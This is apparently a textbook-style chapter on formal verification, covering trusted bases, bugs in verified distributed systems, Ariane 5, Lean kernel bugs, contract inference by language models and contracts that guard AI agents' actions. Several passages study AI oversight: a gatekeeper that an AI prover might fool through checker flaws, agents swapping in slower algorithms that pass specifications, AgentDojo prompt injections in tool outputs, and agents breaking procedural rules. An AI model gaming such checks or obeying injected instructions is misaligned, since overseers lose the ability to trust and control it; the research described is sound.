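Every proof about a real system relies on something unproved, such as the hardware model in the xv6 proof. The *trusted base* is the collective name for all of it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, list what it usually contains:

- the specification, including its assumptions about the network, the disk and anything else outside the program;
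- the tools, such as the verifier, the compiler and the scripts that run them;
- the libraries, operating system and hardware that the program runs on.

It also contains the *shim*, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system. When the verified code outputs a message, for example, the shim converts it to bytes and sends them over the network.

Some projects describe their trusted base in detail. The compiler proof in *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) relies on the HOL4 proof assistant being sound, on the processor implementing Arm's official specification, and on an unverified linker that joins the compiled driver to outside libraries. The project has also proved properties of a driver's source code, but no single theorem yet connects the two results.

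The specification is on the list because a proof checker will accept a vacuous or misstated theorem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for a branch of cryptography, makes this point. The first crash-safety theorem for xv6 had such a flaw and still passed the proof checker.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues examined three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. IronFleet and Verdi make all the servers carry out the same requests in the same order, even if some servers crash. Chapar offers a weaker guarantee called *causal consistency*, under which a client that sees the effect of an update must also see the update. Each system has a machine-checked proof that its code follows its protocol, the rules by which the servers coordinate. The researchers read the code and specifications, and tested the servers with duplicated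 packets, interrupted disk writes and spurious errors from the operating system. They found 16 bugs:

| System | Shim | Tools | Specification | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

They looked specifically for protocol bugs, in a search that took more than eight months.

Nine of the 11 shim bugs could make a server crash or hang. One of Verdi's needed only an ordinary request:

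1. A client sends a request over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but may deliver them in several pieces.
2. The shim asks the operating system for the data once and receives only the first piece.
3. The shim tries to decode that piece as a complete request, fails, and crashes the server.

The fix is to keep collecting pieces until the request is complete. Verdi's proof was still valid, because it covers only what the server does with a request after the shim decodes it.

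Chapar's servers send updates to one another over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets, although the algorithm they follow assumes a reliable network. In the researchers' test, three clients used different servers:

1. Client A sets `key` to "NA" and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and sets `key-effect` to "Reply".
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to client C's server. The server checks that it has already applied everything the update depends on. It has, so it applies the old update again, and `key` goes back to "NA".
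4. Client C reads "Reply" and then "NA". C sees the reply but not the request that prompted it.

Chapar's developers answered that the system is causally consistent if communication behaves as their model assumes. They are right, but UDP does not behave that way. As with the bank's withdrawal programs, nobody had shown that the assumption held.

One of the shim bugs is harder to classify because the function that crashed came from verified code. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of stack memory while listing what the other had missed. The function's proof covered the list it returns but not the memory it needs, so the developers had in effect assumed unlimited memory.

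The specification bugs would have let incorrect programs pass verification. IronFleet's code discards duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. With that version, a bank that received the same deposit request twice could credit it twice. IronFleet's developers said they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. But a team building a payment service on IronFleet would need that property in the specification before it could prove its own code correct.

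Two bugs in IronFleet's tools together caused the build to report success without verifying the program. The package contained a 64-bit theorem prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup. The build script stopped reading the output before it reached the crash message, reported success and produced a working binary. The script would have done the same for any program, including one with a false assertion.

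The researchers then built a set of tests aimed at the trusted base, which caught 13 of the 16 bugs. The tests missed the stack overflow, a check in one of Chapar's example clients that could never fail, and a verifier that reported success when a user interrupted it. Because the researchers designed the tests after finding the bugs, this result shows that tests can catch such bugs, but not how many unknown ones they would find. Fonseca and colleagues also urge care in generalizing from three research prototypes and 16 bugs. They focused on the systems' own code and specifications and excluded bugs in the operating system and hardware, so they may have undercounted problems elsewhere in the trusted base.

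### Ariane 5

An assumption can also hold for years and become false when engineers reuse the component elsewhere. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence because of an assumption that had held for the previous rocket. Nobody had formally verified its software, so the accident is not an example of a failed proof.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The developers had identified seven variables that might be too large to convert, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They left this one unprotected because they believed it could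 not get near the limit. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the number exceeded the limit.

About 37 seconds into the sequence, the number exceeded the limit in the backup unit, in a routine that did nothing useful on Ariane 5 after liftoff. The unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit ran identical software and shut down about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swiveled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart. The designers had provided the backup for random hardware faults, so it did not protect against an error that both units shared.

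The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial reference unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. They also replaced the real unit with a software model in their simulations of the whole flight, partly because they considered the unit fully qualified on its own. The inquiry board concluded that including the real unit could have revealed the fault.

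Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called this a "reuse specification error". They argued that the conversion routine should have had a precondition in its code requiring the horizontal value not to exceed a maximum. Reviewers would then have checked every call against the precondition and found that Ariane 5 violated it. They wrote that contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash and that "Reuse without a contract is sheer folly!" Meyer designed Eiffel, a programming language with built-in preconditions.

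Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubted nearly every step of this argument. The developers thought an overflow improbable, so they might never have written the precondition. If they had written it, they might have got it wrong, as Jézéquel and Meyer did. Their version sets no lower limit, and it takes an integer as input, although the error occurred while converting a floating-point number to an integer. The unit's reviewers would also have lacked the trajectory they needed to check the precondition. Garlington thought a test of the integrated system would have caught the fault without any contracts.

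Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, in which the Ariane software was written, found the case for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing" but agreed that interfaces should state their requirements. Jézéquel replied to the critics that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it. In a 1998 analysis from the University of Bielefeld, Peter Ladkin largely agreed with Garlington that the requirements were at fault, but still thought that programmers should document such range limits.

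A written precondition would have helped only if someone had compared it with the new trajectory. The Inquiry Board recommended both identifying the code's implicit assumptions and including the trajectory in the specification. Jézéquel and Meyer stated the assumption, while Garlington's strongest objection concerns checking whether the environment satisfies it.

### Bugs found in 2026

Several recent bugs affect software that has machine-checked proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the Signal messaging protocol and another that let a counter wrap around to zero, so that the library reused values that must never repeat. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

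Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes three of those four errors, all in ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on an encryption key. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which is in an open dispute with Cryspen, but the errors are easy to check. One formula divides by a power of two and should first add half the divisor, to round to the nearest whole number. The specification instead added 1,664, the right constant for a different formula, so in the one-bit case it turned 0 into 832. A second formula omitted a conversion step. The library's code was correct in both cases. The third error was a lemma stating that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit in a single bit.

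All three bugs survived because the build system accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs. Two were faults in the specification and the third was a fault in the proof, and running the checks would have revealed them all. No sound proof could have shown that the code and the specification agree, because they compute different results. Attempting one would have exposed the mistake, contrary to Symbolic Software's argument that even finished proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition.

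*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), by Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan, gives a longer record for an older library, HACL*. The library has about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, and 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more commonly found bugs in the stubs.

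Another test produced a similar pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attack on lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. An AI agent ran more than 105 million automated tests and found no memory errors in the verified code. It found two bugs elsewhere:

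- The part that reads archive files had no proofs. It trusted the size stated in a file, so a 156-byte file claiming to contain several exabytes crashed the program. This fault lay at the boundary.
- Lean's runtime, the support code behind every compiled Lean program, adds 24 bytes to each request for memory. If the request is close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to about 23 bytes, and the program then writes past the end of that space. This fault lay in the trusted base.

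The proof checker can also be wrong. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it although it was invalid. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report. According to the Lean release notes, the bug was in the kernel, the part that checks every proof, and it also got past the recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources. A week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with an AI model.

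In September, Lean's developers fixed three more flaws that let it accept false proofs. An OpenAI researcher using internal models had reported them. An independent checker had also accepted one of the false proofs, so a second checker can share the first one's mistakes, just as Ariane's backup unit shared the primary unit's fault.

The proof language can also let an author enlarge the trusted base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a Lean command that trusts the result of compiled code, and obtained a false proof through faults in that code. Lean listed the extra assumption among the proof's axioms, so a careful reader could have noticed it.

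Hillel Wayne, in the newsletter *Computer Things*, considers prover bugs far rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong. That is plausible for proofs written in good faith, since the September bugs needed deliberately constructed input. It is less reassuring for a gatekeeper that accepts proofs from an AI system, because a system searching for any proof that passes might find a flaw in the checker.

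### Errors at the edges and in the core

Many of the errors at the edges of verified code would probably have existed without verification. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, makes this point about shims, and Fonseca and colleagues have some evidence for it. They sampled 555 bug reports from one year of work on four unverified distributed systems. Seventeen concerned communication, 21 logs and snapshots, and 8 recovery, the same areas in which the verified systems' shims failed. Another 12 were protocol bugs, with at least one in every system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Still, the search of the verified systems found no protocol bugs.

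Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. An error in verified code remains only if the specification or the verifier has a matching error that hides it, whereas an error in the shim can remain without a second one.

That protection covers only the code in the proof. The Raft protocol, which Verdi implements, has a machine-checked proof, but most programmers implement it by hand. Lim, Primi and Padhye (2026), writing for Antithesis, which sells a testing service, report bugs in every Raft implementation they tested. Raft divides time into numbered terms, with at most one leader in each, and its design assumes that a server handles one event at a time. To save time, HashiCorp's version handles some messages on a separate thread. If a message from a new leader raises the term number while an old leader is preparing an entry, the old leader labels its entry with the new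 term. The other servers then can't tell it from the new leader's entry, and their copies of the data diverge. This interference occurs in the core of the system, so a proof about the code would have had to rule it out.

Verification can make failures at the boundary more likely if people test less because of it. Ariane's engineers left the real unit out of their flight simulations partly because it had passed its own qualification, and a machine-checked proof could lead engineers to do the same. Fonseca and colleagues recommend writing down what the verified code needs from the shim and testing the shim against that list, which is much easier than testing the whole system.

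Extending the proof to cover more of the system also helps. IronFleet's developers proved that their messages always fit into a network packet, an assumption that failed in both Verdi and Chapar. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts of the three systems and no shim bugs. All four of its bugs were in the specification and the tools.

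## Finding the contracts, by algorithm and by AI model

Extending a proof to more of a system means writing more contracts, and the assumptions are usually the hardest part. An assumption is *weaker* than another if it allows more behavior. As with rely conditions, the component's proof fails if an assumption is too weak, while an assumption that is too strong rules out environments where the component has to work, or even every environment.

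For a withdrawal that runs alongside a deposit, the assumption "the balance never falls" avoids both problems, but in larger systems a suitable assumption is hard to find. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems in *You assume, we guarantee* (1998) and found that its success "depends critically" on building suitable simplified models of the other components.

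### Learning an assumption from counterexamples

Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, showed how a program can find the assumption automatically. Their method covers safety properties of components with finitely many states. Let M₁ be the component that needs an assumption, M₂ the rest of the system, and P the property to prove. The one-way rule then requires an assumption A that meets two conditions:

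1. M₁ satisfies P in every environment that satisfies A.
2. M₂ satisfies A.

There is always a *weakest assumption* that meets condition 1. It allows exactly those sequences of shared actions that cannot lead M₁ to violate P, so an environment is safe for M₁ if and only if it satisfies this assumption. The method searches for it with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown set of sequences. L* represents each candidate set as a diagram of states connected by actions, and it gets information in two ways:

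- A *membership query* tests a single sequence of actions. A model checker runs M₁ on that sequence and reports whether P can fail.
- A *conjecture* is a complete candidate assumption, which the model checker tests against both conditions.

If a candidate fails condition 1, it is too weak, and L* uses the failing run to strengthen it. If it meets condition 1 but fails condition 2, the model checker returns a sequence that M₂ can perform but the candidate forbids. The method then runs M₁ on that sequence. If P fails, the complete system has a real bug and the search ends. If P holds, the candidate was too strong, and L* weakens it to allow the sequence.

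The search always ends. If the weakest assumption has n states, L* proposes at most n − 1 wrong candidates, because each candidate has more states than the one before and none has more than n. The weakest assumption meets condition 1 by definition, and if M₂ violates it, the system has a real bug. The search often stops before reaching the weakest assumption, because any assumption that meets both conditions is enough.

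### A small example

Cobleigh and colleagues demonstrate the method on a communication channel with two components, Input and Output. Input accepts an item (`input`), passes it on (`send`) and waits for an acknowledgment (`ack`). Output receives the item (`send`), delivers it (`output`) and acknowledges it (`ack`). The property P is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. Input is M₁, and the assumption concerns the actions `send`, `output` and `ack`.

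1. Membership queries show that starting with `output` violates P, while starting with `send` or `ack` does not. The simplest candidate that fits these answers forbids `output` altogether.
2. This candidate fails condition 1. It allows the run `input`, `send`, `ack`, `input`, which has two inputs with no output in between.
3. The next candidate has two states. The starting state allows `ack`, which changes nothing, and `send`, which leads to the other state. That state allows `output` or another `send`, and either one leads back to the start. An `ack` can therefore no longer come straight after the first `send`. Both conditions hold, which proves P.

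If Output is replaced with a version that can receive several items before it delivers anything, it can perform `send`, `send`, `output`, which the two-state assumption forbids. But Input never sends twice without an acknowledgment in between, so this sequence cannot cause a violation, and the assumption is too strong. After two more conjectures, L* reaches the weakest assumption, which has four states and allows anything after a step that Input cannot take part in.

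### Does learning save work?

Cobleigh and colleagues also tried the method on control software for NASA's K9 Mars rover, where it found that a property did not hold. The largest single check covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 for the whole system, so the method used less memory. However, learning took 8.6 seconds, while checking the whole system took 0.5 seconds.

Later studies disagree about how much learning the assumptions helps. Alur, Madhusudan and Nam (2005) built a version that handles large sets of states at once and reported significant savings. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke reported much less encouraging results in *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008). They tried every way of dividing each test system into two parts, and made the systems larger by adding repeated tasks. Learned assumptions allowed them to check larger systems in only a few cases, and those systems were only slightly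 larger than the ones they could check whole.

The original researchers reported better results the same year. In one of their case studies, using an assumption that mentioned only some of the shared actions had improved on checking the whole system by orders of magnitude. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) automated the choice of actions by starting with a few and adding others only when a counterexample required them. The study that tried every division is probably the better guide to what engineers should expect from an arbitrary system. The case studies show that large gains are possible when components depend on each other through only a few actions. Abd Elkader has since automated the search for assumptions in the circular rule CIRC-AG.

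### Finding invariants one component at a time

Learning with L* needs a finite system, but a distributed protocol should work for any number of servers. Engineers usually verify such a protocol by finding an invariant that implies the safety property. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) observe that these invariants are complicated mainly because every step of the whole system must preserve them. Their method instead finds a *local invariant* for each component, which only that component's steps must preserve.

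The running example is a simplified protocol for committing a database transaction on several machines. Each machine has a resource manager, which either reports that it is prepared or aborts on its own. A central transaction manager orders all the resource managers to commit if every one is prepared, and otherwise to abort. One resource manager must never commit while another aborts.

The transaction manager and the resource managers share no variables and affect each other only through joint actions, namely the prepared reports and the two kinds of order. Contracts can therefore describe those actions without mentioning anyone's private state. For example, the resource managers can guarantee agreement under two assumptions:

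- No commit order arrives until every resource manager has reported that it is prepared.
- Commit orders and abort orders never occur in the same run.

These two assumptions are enough because a resource manager can no longer abort on its own once it has reported that it is prepared. The transaction manager can guarantee both assumptions from its records of which resource managers are prepared and what it has decided.

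Dardik and Kang translate contracts about actions into statements about states, so that existing tools can search for each local invariant. The local invariants joined by "and" form an invariant of the whole system, so no further proof is needed. In two case studies, they found evidence that searching for local invariants can be faster than searching for one global invariant. The larger study covered an industrial protocol from the database company MongoDB that no existing automatic method could handle. Their method found an invariant for it, but only semi-automatically.

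### Asking AI models to restore missing contracts

A language model can propose a contract directly from a program's text. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called DafnyCOMP. Dafny is a programming language in which programmers write contracts beside their code and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. The first version of the benchmark had 300 verified programs, each a chain of two to five functions, with each function's output passed to the next. The researchers deleted the contracts and asked 13 models to write new ones that would let the whole program pass verification.

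Models had verification rates above 58% on earlier benchmarks of single functions, but Xu and colleagues report an average of 3.69% on the chains. Their table of results implies a lower average, about 1.3% after eight attempts per program. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 7%. For the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) expanded the benchmark to 400 programs, 100 of which are not simple chains. The best score on the chains was 2%, again with eight attempts.

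The most common failure, at 39% of the 900 analyzed, was a contract that did not fit the contracts of the functions around it. In one program, a function called `digitSum` adds up the digits of a number, and the next function requires an input of at least 0. The model's contract for `digitSum` omitted the postcondition that the result is at least 0. A sum of digits is never negative, and both functions were correct. But Dafny verifies a call using only the called function's contract, so the proof failed. The two withdrawals approved together failed to compose for the same reason. In another 22% of failures, the code and the model's annotations contradicted each other.

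Xu and colleagues blame the low scores on a fundamental limitation in how these models are built, but the way they made the benchmark suggests that the scores partly reflect missing feedback. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the verified programs by translating them from Python piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of corrections from the verifier. It succeeded on 564 of 1,200 programs, and the benchmark's 300 came from those. When the same model had to restore the contracts without that process, it succeeded on 3.3%. The comparison is loose, because during translation the model could also choose how to write the code. The agents that wrote most of xv6's intermediate specifications also had corrections from a proof checker.

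### Proving given specifications

AI agents can now prove very difficult statements once someone has written the right ones. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a widely used separation logic for concurrent programs. The agent proved every one, with up to 30 attempts per lemma and error messages from the proof checker. Proofs of these lemmas were already public, so the model may have seen some in training. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to the unfinished Lean version of Iris.

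*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) sets a broader task. Its benchmark contains 43 software repositories with 2,705 specifications in Lean. An agent has to write the code and prove that it meets every specification. The agent receives the specifications, so Vero tests a different skill from DafnyCOMP, but the agent still has to find the lemmas and invariants that connect them. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 repositories within 90 minutes each. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.

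GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. A repository has 63 specifications on average, so if failures were independent, the model would prove every specification in a typical repository about 0.02% of the time (0.873^63). It fully proved 63% of the repositories, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of them. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a repository usually depended on the same few missing invariants. Nine of the 16 unfinished repositories had more than ten specifications left to prove.

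They attribute many of these failures to invariants that span several modules. But their measurements suggest that module boundaries matter little, since specifications that mentioned another module failed only slightly more often than others in the same repository. The number of lemmas that had to build on one another predicted failure better. In seven of the eight combinations of agent and task, specifications that needed no supporting lemma in the strongest agent's solution passed 80–84% of the time, compared with 39–51% for those that needed a chain of four or more.

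In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler but less efficient one. The replacements met every specification because the specifications did not require efficiency. A program that depended on the original's speed could then fail even though every proof was valid.

### Models propose, a checker tests

Most existing code has no contracts. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, in which language models propose a contract for every function and a *bounded model checker* tests it. The checker searches every possible run up to a set limit, such as a maximum number of loop repetitions, and returns a concrete counterexample if it finds an error.

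One of their examples is `read_u32`, a C function that reads four bytes starting at address `p` without checking that they exist:

1. A model proposes the precondition that `p` is not null.
2. The checker finds a counterexample in which `p` is not null but fewer than four bytes are available.
3. The system examines the function's callers and finds that they all check the length first, so none of them can cause this error.
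4. A model strengthens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the function now passes.

When the system verifies the callers, it replaces `read_u32` with its contract and checks that each caller satisfies the precondition.

Strengthening a precondition can make any counterexample disappear, including one that reveals a real bug. BMC-Agent therefore accepts a stronger precondition only if the checker finds no existing caller that could violate it. In one experiment, the system rejected 95 proposals over 611 rounds of refinement. This check covers only callers in the code it examines. Outside programs can also call `read_u32`, and one that passes a buffer shorter than the contract requires can still cause an error. The writers of those programs have to check them against the contract. Engineers did not do such a check when they reused Ariane 4's software.

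In 29 Linux driver programs with known errors, the model checker CBMC found 10 of the errors on its own, and BMC-Agent, which uses CBMC, found 18. Sun and colleagues also confirmed 68 defects in 11 other projects and proposed 42 fixes to Linux, 14 of which its maintainers had merged by November 23, 2026.

### Contracts based on what callers expect

A contract inferred from a function's own code may treat a bug as intended behavior. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a C compiler that Claude wrote. One function checks whether a word is a reserved C keyword. To save time, it immediately rejects any word that does not start with one of 16 characters, which wrongly excludes `nullptr`. When a model wrote a contract from the function's code, the contract included the same restriction, so the code satisfied it. A contract based on how the rest of the compiler uses the function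 required it to recognize every keyword, which exposed the bug.

FM-Agent starts at the program's entry points and moves down, deriving each function's contract mainly from what its callers expect. If there are several callers, the basic formula joins their preconditions with "or" and their postconditions with "and". This can produce a contract that no function can satisfy. For example, if one caller passes a positive number and expects a positive result, while another passes a negative number and expects a negative result, the formula requires every result to be both positive and negative. The conjunction of contracts avoids this by requiring each guarantee only when its own assumption holds. FM-Agent has a language model merge the expectations instead of applying the formula, which may also avoid the problem.

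The contracts are in ordinary language, and a language model also judges whether the code meets them. FM-Agent filters out the model's mistakes by reporting a bug only if it can generate a test that triggers the bug. Ding and colleagues found 522 new bugs in AI-written systems that their developers had already tested, with up to 143,000 lines of code each.

Sun and colleagues compared the two tools on VibeOS, a small operating system written largely by AI. They confirmed 20 of the 120 possible bugs that FM-Agent flagged and 21 of the 43 that BMC-Agent flagged. BMC-Agent mostly found memory and arithmetic errors. FM-Agent also found six functions that broke their intended contracts in other ways, such as reporting success after a partial failure, and BMC-Agent found none of that kind. When BMC-Agent finds no error in a function, the result holds only up to the chosen limits and under the inferred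 contracts. A clean result from FM-Agent is not a proof, because the only check is a language model's judgment.

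## Contracts for sequences of AI actions

BMC-Agent and FM-Agent check code that already exists. An AI agent that pays bills or steers a robot chooses its actions during the run, often in response to what the last one did, so nobody can verify the whole sequence in advance. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of methods for giving such systems a quantitative safety guarantee. Each method has three components:

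- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

The verifier can check the AI system's outputs instead of the system itself, so nobody has to understand the neural network that produced them. An untrusted AI can write the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. A gatekeeper would run this check on every proposed action and accept a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

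Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. For one action in a sequence, those effects depend on what the agent does next. If the verifier allowed for every possible later action, even doing nothing would fail verification, because the agent might empty a bank account a minute later. The verifier therefore has to assume that the gatekeeper will check the later actions too. This kind of circular reasoning is sound for safety properties, but it works only if each certificate holds in the state that the earlier actions actually produce.

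The paper gives a formula for sequences in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this probability is about 90%. As with the failure rate for unchecked withdrawals, the bound ε has to hold after every history, not just on average.

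By 2026, researchers had built parts of this program for narrow settings. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for an agent's whole plan. They list assume-guarantee contracts between segments of a plan and between agents among the directions for future research. The review probably missed some work, because one person did the original screening and a repeat of the search found ten more eligible studies.

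### Five approved actions that break a rule

Suppose an agent is organizing a company event and pays from an account that holds $12,000. The company's rule is that the balance must never fall below $5,000, which it needs for payroll. A gatekeeper reads the balance once and checks five actions against it:

| Action | Check against $12,000 | Actual balance afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the caterer's price | No payment | $12,000 |
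| 2. Pay the venue $4,000 | Leaves $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 3. Raise the guest count at the venue | No payment | $7,400 |
| 4. Pay the caterer $2,800 | Leaves $9,200 | $4,600 |
| 5. Email the invitations | No payment | $4,600 |

All five actions pass, and the account ends $400 below the limit. The venue automatically charged $600 for the extra guests, and the certificate for action 3 did not include that charge.

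The payment certificates first need *the state they assume* and *the state they establish*. If b is the balance, a payment of p dollars satisfies this triple:

`{b = n and n − p ≥ 5,000} pay p {b = n − p}`

The gatekeeper can now carry the balance forward from one payment to the next. But if it assumes that raising the guest count doesn't affect the balance, it predicts a final balance of $5,200 and still approves the plan.

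The certificate for action 3 therefore needs a list of what the action may change, so that the gatekeeper can treat everything else as unchanged. A correct list includes the account, and the certificate then has to state the $600 charge. Working backward from the limit, the gatekeeper finds that the plan needs 5,000 + 2,800 + 600 + 4,000 = 12,400 dollars at the start, so it refuses the plan before any money moves. If the agent adds fewer guests and the charge falls to $150, the plan needs $11,950 and leaves $5,050 in the account.

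That prediction fails if a second agent pays a $300 software bill from the same account during the run, which would leave $4,750. Each certificate has to state what interference it tolerates. It could require that nobody else use the account, but the company can't promise that. A better solution is to use holds, which set money aside for approved payments. Let h be the total on hold, and let the bank refuse any hold or payment that would make b − h less than 5,000. The event agent places three holds totaling $6,950. This leaves $5,050 that isn't on hold, so the second agent can spend at most $50 and the bank refuses its $300 payment. When the event agent pays from a hold, b and h fall by the same amount, so b − h doesn't change. Its certificates now tolerate anything that keeps b − h at 5,000 or more and leaves its own holds alone. Every other agent whose payments go through the bank's check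 guarantees both conditions.

A certificate must also state what the action consumes. Suppose the payment to the caterer times out, and the agent doesn't know whether it went through. The organizer's approval is still on record, so the agent might pay again. If the payment uses up a hold the bank placed for it, as spending uses up a typed budget, a second attempt can succeed only if the first failed.

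The remaining entry is *the probability of failure, given the history*. The venue has the company's bank details and could charge the account directly, without a hold. Suppose venues make such unannounced charges after 0.1% of all booking changes, but after 2% of the changes that customers make after paying. Action 3 comes after the payment to the venue, so the 2% rate applies. If the company accepts a 1% risk for the whole run, that rate rules the plan out, although the overall rate would have let it through. The agent can solve the problem by raising the guest count before paying the venue.

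With these six entries, the general argument is short. Write the rule as an invariant, here b − h ≥ 5,000. Consider the period from the end of one action to the end of the next, after any history in which nothing has gone wrong. Certificate i must establish three things about its period, except with probability at most eᵢ:

- The action's precondition holds when the action starts.
- Everyone else's changes stay within what the certificate tolerates.
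- Every step of the action preserves the invariant.

If the invariant fails, some step is the first to break it, and that step falls within the period that one certificate covers. By the union bound, the invariant therefore holds throughout n actions with probability at least 1 − (e₁ + … + eₙ).

### What current systems check

Several systems from 2026 attach contracts to the actions of AI agents, but none of these four covers all six entries:

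| System | State assumed and established | What stays unchanged | Interference | Consumption | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolGate | Recorded facts and tool results | No | No | No | No |
| ContrAgent | Earlier calls and their results | No | Only if visible in the agent's own record | Counts within one session | No |
| CONTINUITY | The request at each security stage | Yes, for fields of the request | Rechecks policy before acting | Single-use permits | No |
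| GARV | Robot's location and status of the rule | Assumes a fixed map | No | No | No |

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to Hoare logic. It gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition, and keeps a record of trusted facts. A tool can run only if its precondition holds in that record. The system then checks the result against the postcondition and updates the record only if the result passes.

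ToolGate was tested on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks on real tool servers. Across three kinds of task, GPT-5.2's average success rate was 57.0% with ToolGate, 51.5% with the best competing planner, and 37.6% with ToolGate's contract checks switched off. The checks rejected 29.4% of tool calls, 17.6% before the tool ran and 11.8% afterward.

Rejecting a tool's result after the tool has run protects the record but can't undo what the tool did. In one of the paper's examples, a weather service leaves out the humidity, so ToolGate discards the answer and asks a different service. Retrying is harmless for a weather report, but if a payment tool moved the money and returned an incomplete receipt, the same procedure could try another payment tool and pay twice.

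ToolGate also doesn't check invariants at run time. Its postconditions describe the tool's result, but a separate function computes the new record, so someone has to prove for each tool that this function preserves the invariant. Even then, the invariant would apply only to the record, and the things it describes, such as a bank balance, can change without any tool call.

Checking rules about the order or number of actions requires a record of earlier actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) introduces ContrAgent, which checks contracts against the whole sequence of an agent's tool calls. For example, a contract can forbid refunds that come before an approval or exceed $42. ContrAgent blocks a call as soon as it detects a violation that no later action could repair, and it can also grade a finished run. Its code derives from software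 by Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

The main test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks governed by written procedures. On tasks that the procedures forbid, an unguarded agent did the right thing 32% of the time, compared with 98% for the same agent with ContrAgent. The guarded agent still completed 90% of the permitted tasks, compared with 91% when unguarded. With a second language model as the guard instead, the agent was just as safe but completed only 24% of the permitted tasks.

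Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain an attacker's instructions. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut their success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Contracts learned from the attacks cut it to 1.7%, but the test used those same attacks. When ContrAgent checked 571 finished runs for unsafe behavior, 97% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 87% of the unsafe runs. On another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 solved 25–60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field, but it never did so without breaking at least one procedural rule. Almost every successful run broke a rule against sending text and calling a tool in the same turn, so the result overstates how dangerous those runs were.

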